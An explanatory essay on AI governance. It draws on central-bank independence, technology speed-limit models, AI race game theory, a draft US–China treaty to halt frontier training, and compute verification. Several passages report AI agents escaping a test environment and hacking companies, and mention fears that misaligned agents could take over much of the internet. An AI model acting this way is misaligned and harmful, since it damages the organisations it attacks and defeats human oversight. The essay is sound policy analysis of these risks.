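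Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, suggested tying the banker's rewards to actual inflation. In the example, a penalty of 4 for each percentage point of inflation would exactly cancel the benefit of surprise inflation, so a banker who otherwise shared the public's aims would choose zero inflation.

The difference between the two proposals is clearer when the benefit of surprise inflation varies. Suppose *b* is 2 in good years and 6 in bad ones, both equally likely, and the central bank learns which kind of year it is only after people have set their wages. A negative loss means society does better than it would if inflation were always zero.

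| Who sets inflation | Good year | Bad year | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government without a commitment | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Fixed rule of zero | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rogoff's banker, with *a* = 10 | 0.2% | 0.6% | −0.2 |
| Banker under Walsh's contract | −1% | 1% | −1 |

This value of *a* is the best one for Rogoff's banker here, but the contract still does much better. It adds the same penalty for each percentage point of inflation, which removes the average temptation to inflate without weakening the bank's response to a bad year. Lars Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that an inflation target can sometimes have the same effect. In this example, the government would tell the bank to aim two percentage points below the inflation rate the government wanted.

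New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 came fairly close to Walsh's idea before he published it. The finance minister and the bank's governor agreed on a public target, at first inflation of 0 to 2%, and the government could dismiss a governor who performed badly. Ministers could override the target, but they had to do so openly. Inflation had exceeded 10% for much of the 1970s and 1980s, and by the end of 1991 it was below 2%, but some of that fall came before the Act, and unemployment rose above 10%. When underlying inflation went slightly over the target in the mid-1990s, the governor kept his job, and the government soon widened the target to 0 to 3%. The threat of dismissal may still have kept him careful.

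### Do independent central banks deliver?

The evidence for central bank independence looks strong at first. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, averaged about 3%, while New Zealand (before its reform) and Spain averaged around 8%. The averages cover 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's textbook chart of the results, *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Alesina and Summers found little sign that independence affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so low inflation seemed to have no downside.

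With only sixteen countries, however, it is hard to tell whether independence caused low inflation or countries that disliked inflation chose both. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* adds that scoring legal features involves judgement, and that some studies mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, when central banks behave quite differently. Later reforms elsewhere reduced inflation mainly in countries with moderate limits on politicians' power. Politicians who faced weak limits could presumably ignore the law, while countries with strong limits may have had little need for reform.

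Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that countries keep inflation low mainly because financial interests oppose it. Banks tend to lose from unexpected inflation, know the subject well and have regular access to officials. He scored countries on how effectively their banks could oppose inflation. A country gained up to one point each for letting banks combine several kinds of business, for having someone other than the central bank supervise them, and for being a federation. It lost points for a fragmented legislature, in which a national lobby has less influence.

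Among seventeen OECD countries from 1950 to 1989, a typical difference in this score was associated with inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower. When Posen controlled for the score, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. He also noted that reducing inflation seems to eliminate at least as many jobs under an independent bank as under a less independent one, so somebody always has a reason to oppose lowering inflation.

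Posen's score measures conditions that should help bankers lobby, not their actual lobbying, and federations might have lower inflation for other reasons. Still, his account explains why independence achieves little in some countries. Where inflation has been very high for years, as in Brazil, banks have adapted to it and may have little interest in stopping it. A central bank there would have lost the banks' support, even if it were legally independent.

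Bennett McCallum objected to the theory itself in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He thought a central bank could simply choose not to attempt inflation surprises, since they never work on average. If it cannot, he argued, a contract with the government will "merely relocate" the problem. In the example, a government that has imposed Walsh's penalty can wait until people have set their wages and then waive the penalty. It would gain 4, as much as it would by breaking its own promise.

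Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, replied that political institutions can make a contract slow or difficult to renegotiate. Delay is especially useful in monetary policy because, if changing the central bank's law takes a year, people have time to raise their wage demands, and the government can no longer gain from surprise inflation. But an AI developer would gain just as much from the repeal of a safety law if everyone expected it. Slow procedures would therefore protect an AI regulator less than they protect a central bank.

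Politicians can also pressure a central bank without changing the law that governs it. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues found that appointments of governors have become more political since the 1980s, especially after reforms meant to protect central banks from interference. Countries that made political appointments also had worse inflation and less financial stability.

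The US Federal Reserve has recently come under this kind of pressure. President Trump repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and in August 2025 he said he was firing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The law lets a president remove a governor only for cause, and the Supreme Court let her stay while it considered her case. In January 2026, Fed chair Jerome Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened a criminal indictment over his testimony about building renovations. He called this a pretext for pressuring the Fed over interest rates.

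Some of the Fed's defenders were the people Posen would expect. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, warned that weakening the Fed's independence would probably raise expected inflation and interest rates. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate committee that considers Fed appointments, said he would oppose new ones until the legal matter was settled. An agency defended only by scattered members of the public would have had a harder time keeping its independence.

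### What an AI regulator would need

A central bank has a measurable target, because a statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month or quarter. The danger from AI has no comparable measure. A regulator could measure the computing power that developers use in training, but as training methods improve, developers can build a more dangerous model with less computing power. Anthropic has had difficulty telling whether its models had crossed its own thresholds, which suggests that direct measures of capability are not yet reliable enough either.

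Central banks also find out fairly quickly if they are failing. Prices usually start to rise too fast within a year or two, and investors may demand higher interest before that. AI gives quick signals of some smaller harms, such as the break-ins by models under test, but not of the worst ones. Suppose a careful regulator allows a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careless one allows 2%. The careful one has a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has an 82% chance. A contract that rewarded results, like Walsh's, would reward them almost equally. It would have to reward precautions instead, and someone would have to judge whether the precautions were any good.

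Too much of the expertise on advanced AI is inside the companies that develop it. The staff of a large central bank know about as much about inflation as anyone in the private sector. By contrast, the American government has a small group of AI specialists at CAISI, while developers can study their own models for months before anyone else sees them. Britain's Climate Change Committee shows that a government can assemble independent experts on a long-term problem, though they can only advise.

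The hardest part of the central bank model to reproduce for AI may be a constituency that defends it. Banks dislike inflation, and they also know more about it than any other industry and have the best access to officials. In AI, the industry with the most expertise is the one the regulator would have to restrain. Auditors, insurers and developers that already comply may defend some AI rules, but probably less reliably than banks defend low inflation.

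AI governance partly meets three of the four conditions. It has some expertise, the beginnings of a constituency, and a quick signal, though only for lesser harms. It has no good target. A central bank also sets its interest rate itself, whereas an AI regulator would have to make companies obey.

### Slower adoption while society learns

A regulator with no reliable measure of danger might reasonably wait for better information. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which many sectors can adopt a productive but possibly dangerous technology, and society gradually learns how dangerous it is. In this model, it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt it too quickly. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical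 progress is a reason to adopt more slowly.

A simplified two-year example shows how this can happen. A technology has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case it brings gains of 10 in the first year and 10*g* in the second, where *g* is its growth. If it is harmful, it brings no gains, and a society that has adopted it cannot go back and suffers damage of 30*g* in the second year. Society can adopt the technology immediately or wait a year and find out whether it is safe.

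Adopting at once is worth 0.8(10 + 10*g*) − 0.2 × 30*g* = 8 + 2*g* on average, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 10*g* = 8*g*. If the technology grows by 10%, adopting at once is better, by 10.2 to 8.8, but if it grows by 50%, waiting is better, by 12 to 11. Faster growth increases the damage society avoids by waiting but not the first-year gain it gives up.

The case for delay depends heavily on the assumption that society learns simply by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that if people learn about harms only by using AI, there is generally a case for adopting it faster. In the example, a society that learned nothing during its year of waiting would give up an expected gain of 8 in the first year and face the same gamble in the second. Frontier AI probably involves both kinds of learning. Deployment reveals many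 ordinary failures, but researchers can also learn by studying an existing model for longer, and waiting to learn from a catastrophe would mean suffering terrible harm.

### A cap that the regulator would want to keep

Amodei has proposed putting a speed limit on AI into federal law. A legislature would normally worry that a future regulator might abandon such a limit, but *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes conditions under which a regulator would always want to keep it. In the paper's model, one firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be beneficial or harmful, and it can never scale back down. The model allows for learning both by waiting and by doing. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and may know much more.

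The regulator cares about society as a whole, while the firm is keener to go ahead. Suppose the technology would bring society a gain of 10 if it is beneficial and a loss of 10 if it is harmful, and the firm would receive the whole gain but bear only half the loss. Society should go ahead only if the chance that the technology is beneficial is above 50%, but the firm wants to go ahead if the chance is above 33%. At 40%, then, the firm wants to go ahead and the regulator disagrees. If private tests convince the firm that the chance is only 30%, it stops voluntarily, as the regulator would want.

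Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is a cap that changes over time. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows then. The firm may scale up to that level untaxed, but no further. If the regulator would choose a scale of 100 this year and 150 next year, those are the caps, though bad news in the meantime could keep next year's at 100. A firm that stays below the cap this year may catch up next year, so the policy limits the total scale reached by each date, not the size of each increase.

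The first theorem is that no policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee than a cap on the firm's pace, whatever the firm privately learns and however much keener than society it is to go ahead, within the model's limits. The regulator need not worry about a firm that goes more slowly than the cap allows, because if the firm wants to hold back despite being keener to proceed, society should want to as well.

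Under the second theorem, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this cap is the only time-consistent policy with that guarantee. Time-consistent here means that the regulator never has an alternative policy that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. For instance, a policy that paid the firm to keep expanding up to the cap could offer the same guarantee at the start. But the regulator would later want to cancel the payments, because they discourage the firm from stopping when it privately learns something bad.

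A government that has promised low inflation gains by surprising people with higher inflation after they have set their wages. The regulator in this model has nobody to surprise, because it sets the cap at each date to what it thinks best at that date. It does not need a contract, a reputation or a stricter person in charge.

A tax on scaling up would be riskier than a cap. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) showed that a firm facing only a tax might keep going because each step without a disaster makes it just optimistic enough to take the next. Society might have wanted to stop long before, and there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be. A cap prevents this, but the regulator should move it only when its own beliefs change. A regulator with little expertise would therefore leave the cap too low for a safe technology or miss a reason to tighten it.

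These results depend on the regulator's aims staying the same. Present bias could lead the regulator to raise the cap once the gains became immediate. A change of government could have the same effect, as could an industry that had grown powerful in the way Callander describes. The theorem rules out the temptation that a well-meaning regulator would face, which was the whole problem in the inflation model but is probably a small part of the problem for AI.

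The model also leaves out investments like the houses on the flood plain. If developers spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, believing that no government would leave them idle, keeping the cap low will cost more, and the regulator may prefer to raise it. The developers would then have gained by ignoring the cap when they built. Limiting data-centre construction early might serve the same purpose as banning houses on the flood plain.

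Enforcement is simple in the model because the regulator can see how far the firm has gone, and the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite. Real fines are finite, and outsiders cannot easily see what a data centre is doing. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. Writing in June 2026, they thought AI might still be some distance from needing such a policy, because more powerful systems had not yet caused significant harm. The testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public a month later.

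The model has only one firm, so no rival can overtake it while it waits. A real regulator might want to raise its cap whenever a foreign developer moved ahead, even without learning anything new about the danger. The foreign regulator would have the same reason to raise its own.

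## Proposals for the United States and China to slow AI together

A government that slows its own AI developers risks falling behind one that does not. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help countries prepare to slow down together. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked at least two companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

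### Building the brakes first

The letter's signers wanted countries to work together on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

People who disagree about the danger can still agree to build the tools for a slowdown. Suppose the tools cost 1 to build, a slowdown costs 20, and a slowdown prevents a loss of 100 if the danger is real. If someone thinks the probability that the danger is real is *p*, they should want to slow down now only if 100*p* is more than 20, which means *p* is above 20%. If evidence will settle the question before anyone has to decide, building the tools has an expected value of *p*(100 − 20) − 1, which is positive if *p* is above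 1.25%. Anyone whose estimate is between 1.25% and 20% could therefore sign the letter and still oppose a slowdown today.

This assumes that the evidence arrives in time and that governments follow it. If governments would slow down as soon as they had the tools, regardless of the evidence, anyone below 21% should oppose building them. If governments would never use the tools, the money would be wasted. So agreement on building the tools is only weak evidence that the same people will agree to use them, when the cost of 20 falls mostly on their own companies.

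Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thinks the signers chose their words well, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures. He quotes a complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that "address emerging risks" could mean containing models that hack other companies or preventing machines from wiping out humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and thinks this is deliberate. The ambiguity may cause trouble later, since signers worried about such different dangers would probably want to slow AI development at different times.

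Mowshowitz relays an early count in which the signers made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Many senior researchers signed, but the letter is weak evidence about the views of the large majority of employees who did not. IFP, a Washington think tank, turned the request into more specific recommendations. It wants the American government to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

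### Amodei's three steps and the incident hotline

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter and called for slower progress now. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, he wrote, because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the OpenAI incident could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

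1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

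Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving developers enough time to make their models safe, not halting training. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that researchers now need to study, but that an extra year or two today could greatly reduce the risk. In his November essay, he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted to keep American export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety.

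The first step supports the other two, because a limit on pace achieves little if nobody can check whether companies keep to it. But evaluators inside American companies would reassure China only if China trusted them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed slowing the race. A uniform limit tends to protect whoever is ahead. However, Amodei's second and third steps need governments, so he was not proposing that the industry set the pace entirely on its own.

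Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping took a small step towards coordination at a summit in Washington on 25 September. Negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks a few days earlier, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) say the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

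Neither measure limits what anyone may build, but a hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a model escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese bank, China might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the United States, and both governments would want a quick way to talk. An agreement to talk in an emergency is therefore close to self-enforcing, unlike an agreement to stop training models.

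The dialogue could help prepare such an agreement if the right people attend. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an earlier meeting, held in Geneva in May 2024, as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Trump and Xi also seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control.

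### How a future lead can spoil a bargain

War harms both sides, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon gave several reasons why they sometimes fail in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). One is that a state may expect its rival to grow stronger and then demand better terms. Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) developed this into a general account of conflict between states that know each other's strength and intentions. The rising state would like to promise not to use its future power, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it has that power.

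Suppose countries A and B can share benefits worth 100 this year and a total of 900 in later years. An even split gives each 500. If they instead compete now, through a race or a war, each has a 50% chance of taking everything and loses 50 whatever the outcome. Competing is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450 to each, so both prefer to share.

Suppose A spends the first year secretly building an AI lead that would give it an 80% chance of winning a later contest. B could then expect only 0.2 × 900 − 50 = 130 from fighting, so A can offer B 130 of the later benefits and keep 770. With its 50 from the first year, B would end up with 180. If B expects this, it will start the contest now and get 450. B's distrust also hurts A, which gets 450 instead of the 500 it would have had from an honest split.

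Even if A tried to win B's trust by giving it the whole 100 this year, B's total would be only 230. B could then tolerate a rise in A's chance of winning from 50% to about 56% at most. Slow or small shifts in power leave room for a bargain. AI is worrying because people on both sides believe it could cause a large and sudden shift, which would leave no such room.

B can accept an even split without being certain that A is honest. If B puts the chance that A is secretly building the lead at *q*, an even split is worth 500 − 320*q* to B, which is more than 450 as long as *q* is below about 16%. Without inspections, B has good reason to put the chance much higher, since A stands to gain 320 by cheating. Verification would have to bring B's estimate below that threshold, and B would have to reassure A in the same way.

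### Three models of the race

Whether states would want such an agreement depends on what they expect from racing. "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to its safety level. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other's success. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

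When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ with a safety level of *s*, the other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader will therefore lose if it chooses a safety level above Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* at 0.5, that limit is 0.6. Between bitter enemies, with *e* at 1, the limit is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

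More teams and closer races also tend to make the outcome worse in this model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams may take greater risks when they know how capable their rivals are. This complicates arms control because inspections give each side that information. The problem matters most if the agreement collapses and the race resumes.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about races in general. It lists five conditions under which the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome that no actor would want to depart from alone, is that everyone races: (1) there are several independent actors, (2) each has two options, and its choice can harm the others, (3) each does better by racing, whatever the others do, (4) all would be better off if everyone held back, and (5) enforcement is difficult. A corrected version, dated November 2026, shows that the third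 and fourth conditions are enough if the actors choose only once.

That result is correct, but it follows almost directly from the assumption that racing is the better choice whatever the others do. The paper also gives conditions under which repeated play can sustain cooperation, through the threat that everyone will race once somebody cheats. Suppose each country gets a payoff of 3 a month if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 5. Each country values the next month's payoff at 90% of the present month's. Holding back is then the better choice if the other side would discover cheating within six months, but not if cheating could stay hidden for seven. The threat would also fail if one secret advance could end the contest for good.

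In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the appeal of racing depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to its rival, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms each state by *C*. *C* can be larger than 1, so losing control of AI can harm a state more than a safe win would benefit it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not allow for this.

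Take two equally capable states that both think the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1. In one of the paper's settings, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The paper's formulas then give these outcomes:

| Cost of a catastrophe, compared with the value of a safe win | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 times | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other |
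| More than 8.9 times | Both pause |

In the first row, the model's result matches that of *The Tragedy of Productivity*, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both paused. In the second row, each state wants to pause if the other does but fears pausing alone, so they need assurance more than penalties. A smaller prize also helps, since the lower boundary falls from 1.6 to about 0.3 if the loser would still enjoy half the benefits of the winner's AI.

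Unequal states may behave differently. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both race or both pause, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses even while the other state races. The weaker state races because it sees the leader's caution as its only chance to win. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. An American government that expected this would be reluctant to pause first.

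The two papers disagree mainly about what leaders believe, which neither measures directly. Roussel and colleagues argue from polls, open letters and new government institutes that leaders are becoming more worried. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. Their "pause" is also mild, because in the model somebody still wins the race, safely, after both states pause. An agreement that nobody builds superintelligence for decades would also rule out winning, and a state that expects to win would be harder to persuade.

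### A draft treaty

Researchers at MIRI have drafted an agreement of that more demanding kind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt AI progress, possibly for decades, until it can continue safely. The two countries would form an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. People could keep using existing AI systems.

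The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban would start at a hundredth of the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's first duties, and below the scale of some models already in public use, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

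To enforce these limits, coalition members would first find the world's AI chips, using sales records, power consumption, intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

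Under this limit, a site with 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A secret project would therefore have to link many small sites. A hundred such sites could in theory do the work in about two weeks, although the connections between them would slow them down and they would be harder to hide than a single site. But a single site could pass the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so inspectors would probably miss some of the smaller runs.

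Inspectors at monitored sites would check whether chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Scher and colleagues think this would at first require constant physical access. They hope tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could later replace many inspections and allow more kinds of use.

Limits on computing would weaken if training methods kept improving. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much after three years as one 27 times larger does now. The draft therefore also restricts research that brings superintelligence closer or would make the agreement harder to verify. This is probably its weakest part, because a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads or notes and is harder for inspectors to find than chips. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find such work, but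 reporting the government is much more dangerous for scientists in some countries than in others.

Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries agreed to pause, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. A country outside the treaty could therefore overtake its members, which no outsider can do in Barrett's climate model. To prevent this, their draft treaty includes export controls and sanctions against states that refuse to join, and action to disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. The draft is technically detailed, but Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

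### Why verification gets harder during a pause

A country that finds its rival cheating needs enough time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how that time shrinks. In the paper's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader and at first gets about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader's work. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

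Both countries then agree to pause. Neither model improves, but each country keeps building data centres, and its computing power doubles every six months. A secret project therefore moves faster the later in the pause it starts. After two years of pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The time does not fall further because extra computing power speeds up the follower's own research but does not help it learn from a leader whose model has stopped improving.

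Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a secret project in any month. They would have a 72% chance of finding it over 12 months, but only a 47% chance over six. To get back to 72% in six months, they would have to nearly double their monthly chance to 19%, which would require more inspections, access and money.

In Gan's model, an agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The follower's catch-up time has to stay above about 6.9 months for that, and it falls below this level after 18.9 months. Several changes would move the date:

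| Change to the example | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do verified safety research during the pause | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Gan took several of his inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed others, including what each country stands to gain. But the direction of the effect seems robust, and the effect is a serious problem for long pauses. In the project's Plan A, the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. If the pause in Gan's example lasted that long, the follower would need only a little over one month to catch up, according to his equations.

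Negotiators could slow the growth of each country's ability to cheat by limiting the number of chips as well as their use. That would make the agreement more expensive, since the same chips also run existing models for customers. Tracking chips, as the MIRI draft proposes, would show each country how fast the other's ability to cheat was growing but would not stop that growth.

By keeping China short of chips, U.S. export controls may make an agreement easier to verify. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But China would be agreeing to stay behind, and might reasonably ask for better access to chips in return. Amodei wants both the controls and China's cooperation, and it is unclear how much the United States would have to loosen the controls to get that cooperation.

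### Proving one's own restraint

The United States might also have to convince China that it would not misuse a lead it already had. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the risk that other governments would attack first if they believed, even mistakenly, that American AI could threaten their countries' survival. The United States would then benefit from a credible promise not to use its AI in that way.

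The simplest option is a public promise, but it would reassure a rival only if breaking it would cost a government more in reputation than it would gain. In the earlier example, A gains 320 by exploiting its lead, so staking a reputation worth 50 would not reassure B. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and that a country with overwhelming power would need other countries' trust less than before.

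They also describe a type shift problem, in which a state's intentions change. The officials who made the promise may leave office, or power may change what they want. China has some reason to worry about this, since the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. China's leaders could change their minds too, and they face fewer domestic checks if they do.

Other commitment devices would make misuse difficult. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that shape a model's behaviour, designing hardware that cannot support certain capabilities, and changing who may authorise the use of powerful systems. Some of their more speculative ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet. A rival would also have to verify these changes, and could fear that a second, unrestricted model was running elsewhere.

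The task is easier if rivals are unsure that a decisive lead is possible. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI could give any country such a lead, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60% chance that it would then use it against China. The combined chance is 15%, just under the 16% that B could tolerate in the earlier example. A promise that lowered China's estimate of the chance of hostile use from 60% to 40% would cut the combined chance to 10%. An imperfect signal of restraint may therefore be enough, at least until AI progress makes a decisive lead look much more likely.

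### Would China cheat?

Both China and the United States would have a motive to cheat. An agreement between rivals has to work without trust, so Gan concentrates on how quickly each country can respond to cheating by the other. A stronger objection is that China could hide its work more easily, because its press and courts are less free and its scientists have more to fear from reporting a violation. Chip inspections would partly make up for this, but interviews with researchers would not.

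The objection also depends on what a lead is worth. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must stay ahead because leading countries can shape the rules that govern AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If a small advantage would not lead to domination, cheating would gain a country less and do less harm, so weaker inspections would be enough. People who expect even a brief lead to be decisive have the most reason both to want a treaty and to fear that the other side will break it.

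### Could the United States slow down alone?

*America First*, a post from the newsletter mtslive, suggests that the United States may not need China's agreement to slow Chinese AI. Chinese developers improve their models partly by training them on the output of American ones. If they rely heavily on this, slower progress in America's public models would slow Chinese developers too. The author calls the idea speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models. The post also notes that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use.

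In Gan's example, a follower that learns mostly from the leader takes 12 months to close a six-month gap, which gives this argument some support. But Gan derived the 81% figure from his model's other assumptions, and nobody has observed it. Even if it is right, the leader can pause for at most a year before the follower catches up. That is easily long enough for delays like Anthropic's six weeks in 2026, but may be too short for the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would help.

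A country that slows down alone could also increase the danger. Gan tested a domestic rule that capped the risk American developers could take each month. The rule reduced the chance that they would cause a catastrophe but raised the overall chance of one, because it slowed them late in the process, when the other country could catch up by building very capable models of its own. Releasing models to the public more slowly would avoid some of this problem while still limiting what foreign developers could copy, but it would not address the automated research inside American companies that worried the letter's signers.

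### Who would control the agreement?

The MIRI draft would give two governments control of a powerful authority that could find every large group of AI chips and forbid research. Other countries might see the treaty as a way for those two countries to preserve their lead. According to *America First*, Chinese leaders have warned against "new historical injustices" in AI. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly when technology changes. They acknowledge that their plan could help authoritarian governments but think the present course is riskier.

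A race would also concentrate power, in whichever company or state won it, but negotiators can write limits on a treaty council's power in advance. They could require the council to renew the ban every few years, for instance, or give other members a vote on research restrictions. However, either government could demand concessions each time the ban came up for renewal, and a larger council would respond more slowly to a violation.

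Speed matters more here than in the model of technology speed limits, which doesn't include rivals. Starting with two countries may be a reasonable compromise. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the pacing letter, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start with, and that many other countries would follow them.

### What would a pause give up?

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. People who would die during a pause have a strong claim against it. The MIRI draft would let medical researchers keep using current systems, but patients would go without any treatments that more capable models might have discovered.

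How long a pause is worthwhile depends on how many years of future benefits one counts. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. A one-year pause gives up one fiftieth of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about two percentage points. A 20-year pause gives up 20 of the 50 years, so even if it eliminated the risk, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe without it were above 40%.

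If we count benefits over the next 1,000 years instead, the 20-year pause gives up only 2% of them and looks well worth it. Most of those benefits would go to people not yet born, while patients, workers and investors alive now would bear the losses. Scher and colleagues' plan makes most sense to someone who gives future people nearly as much weight as people alive now or thinks that catastrophe is very likely. Amodei's extra year or two would require a much smaller sacrifice from the present generation, and Gan's example suggests that two governments might be able to verify it.
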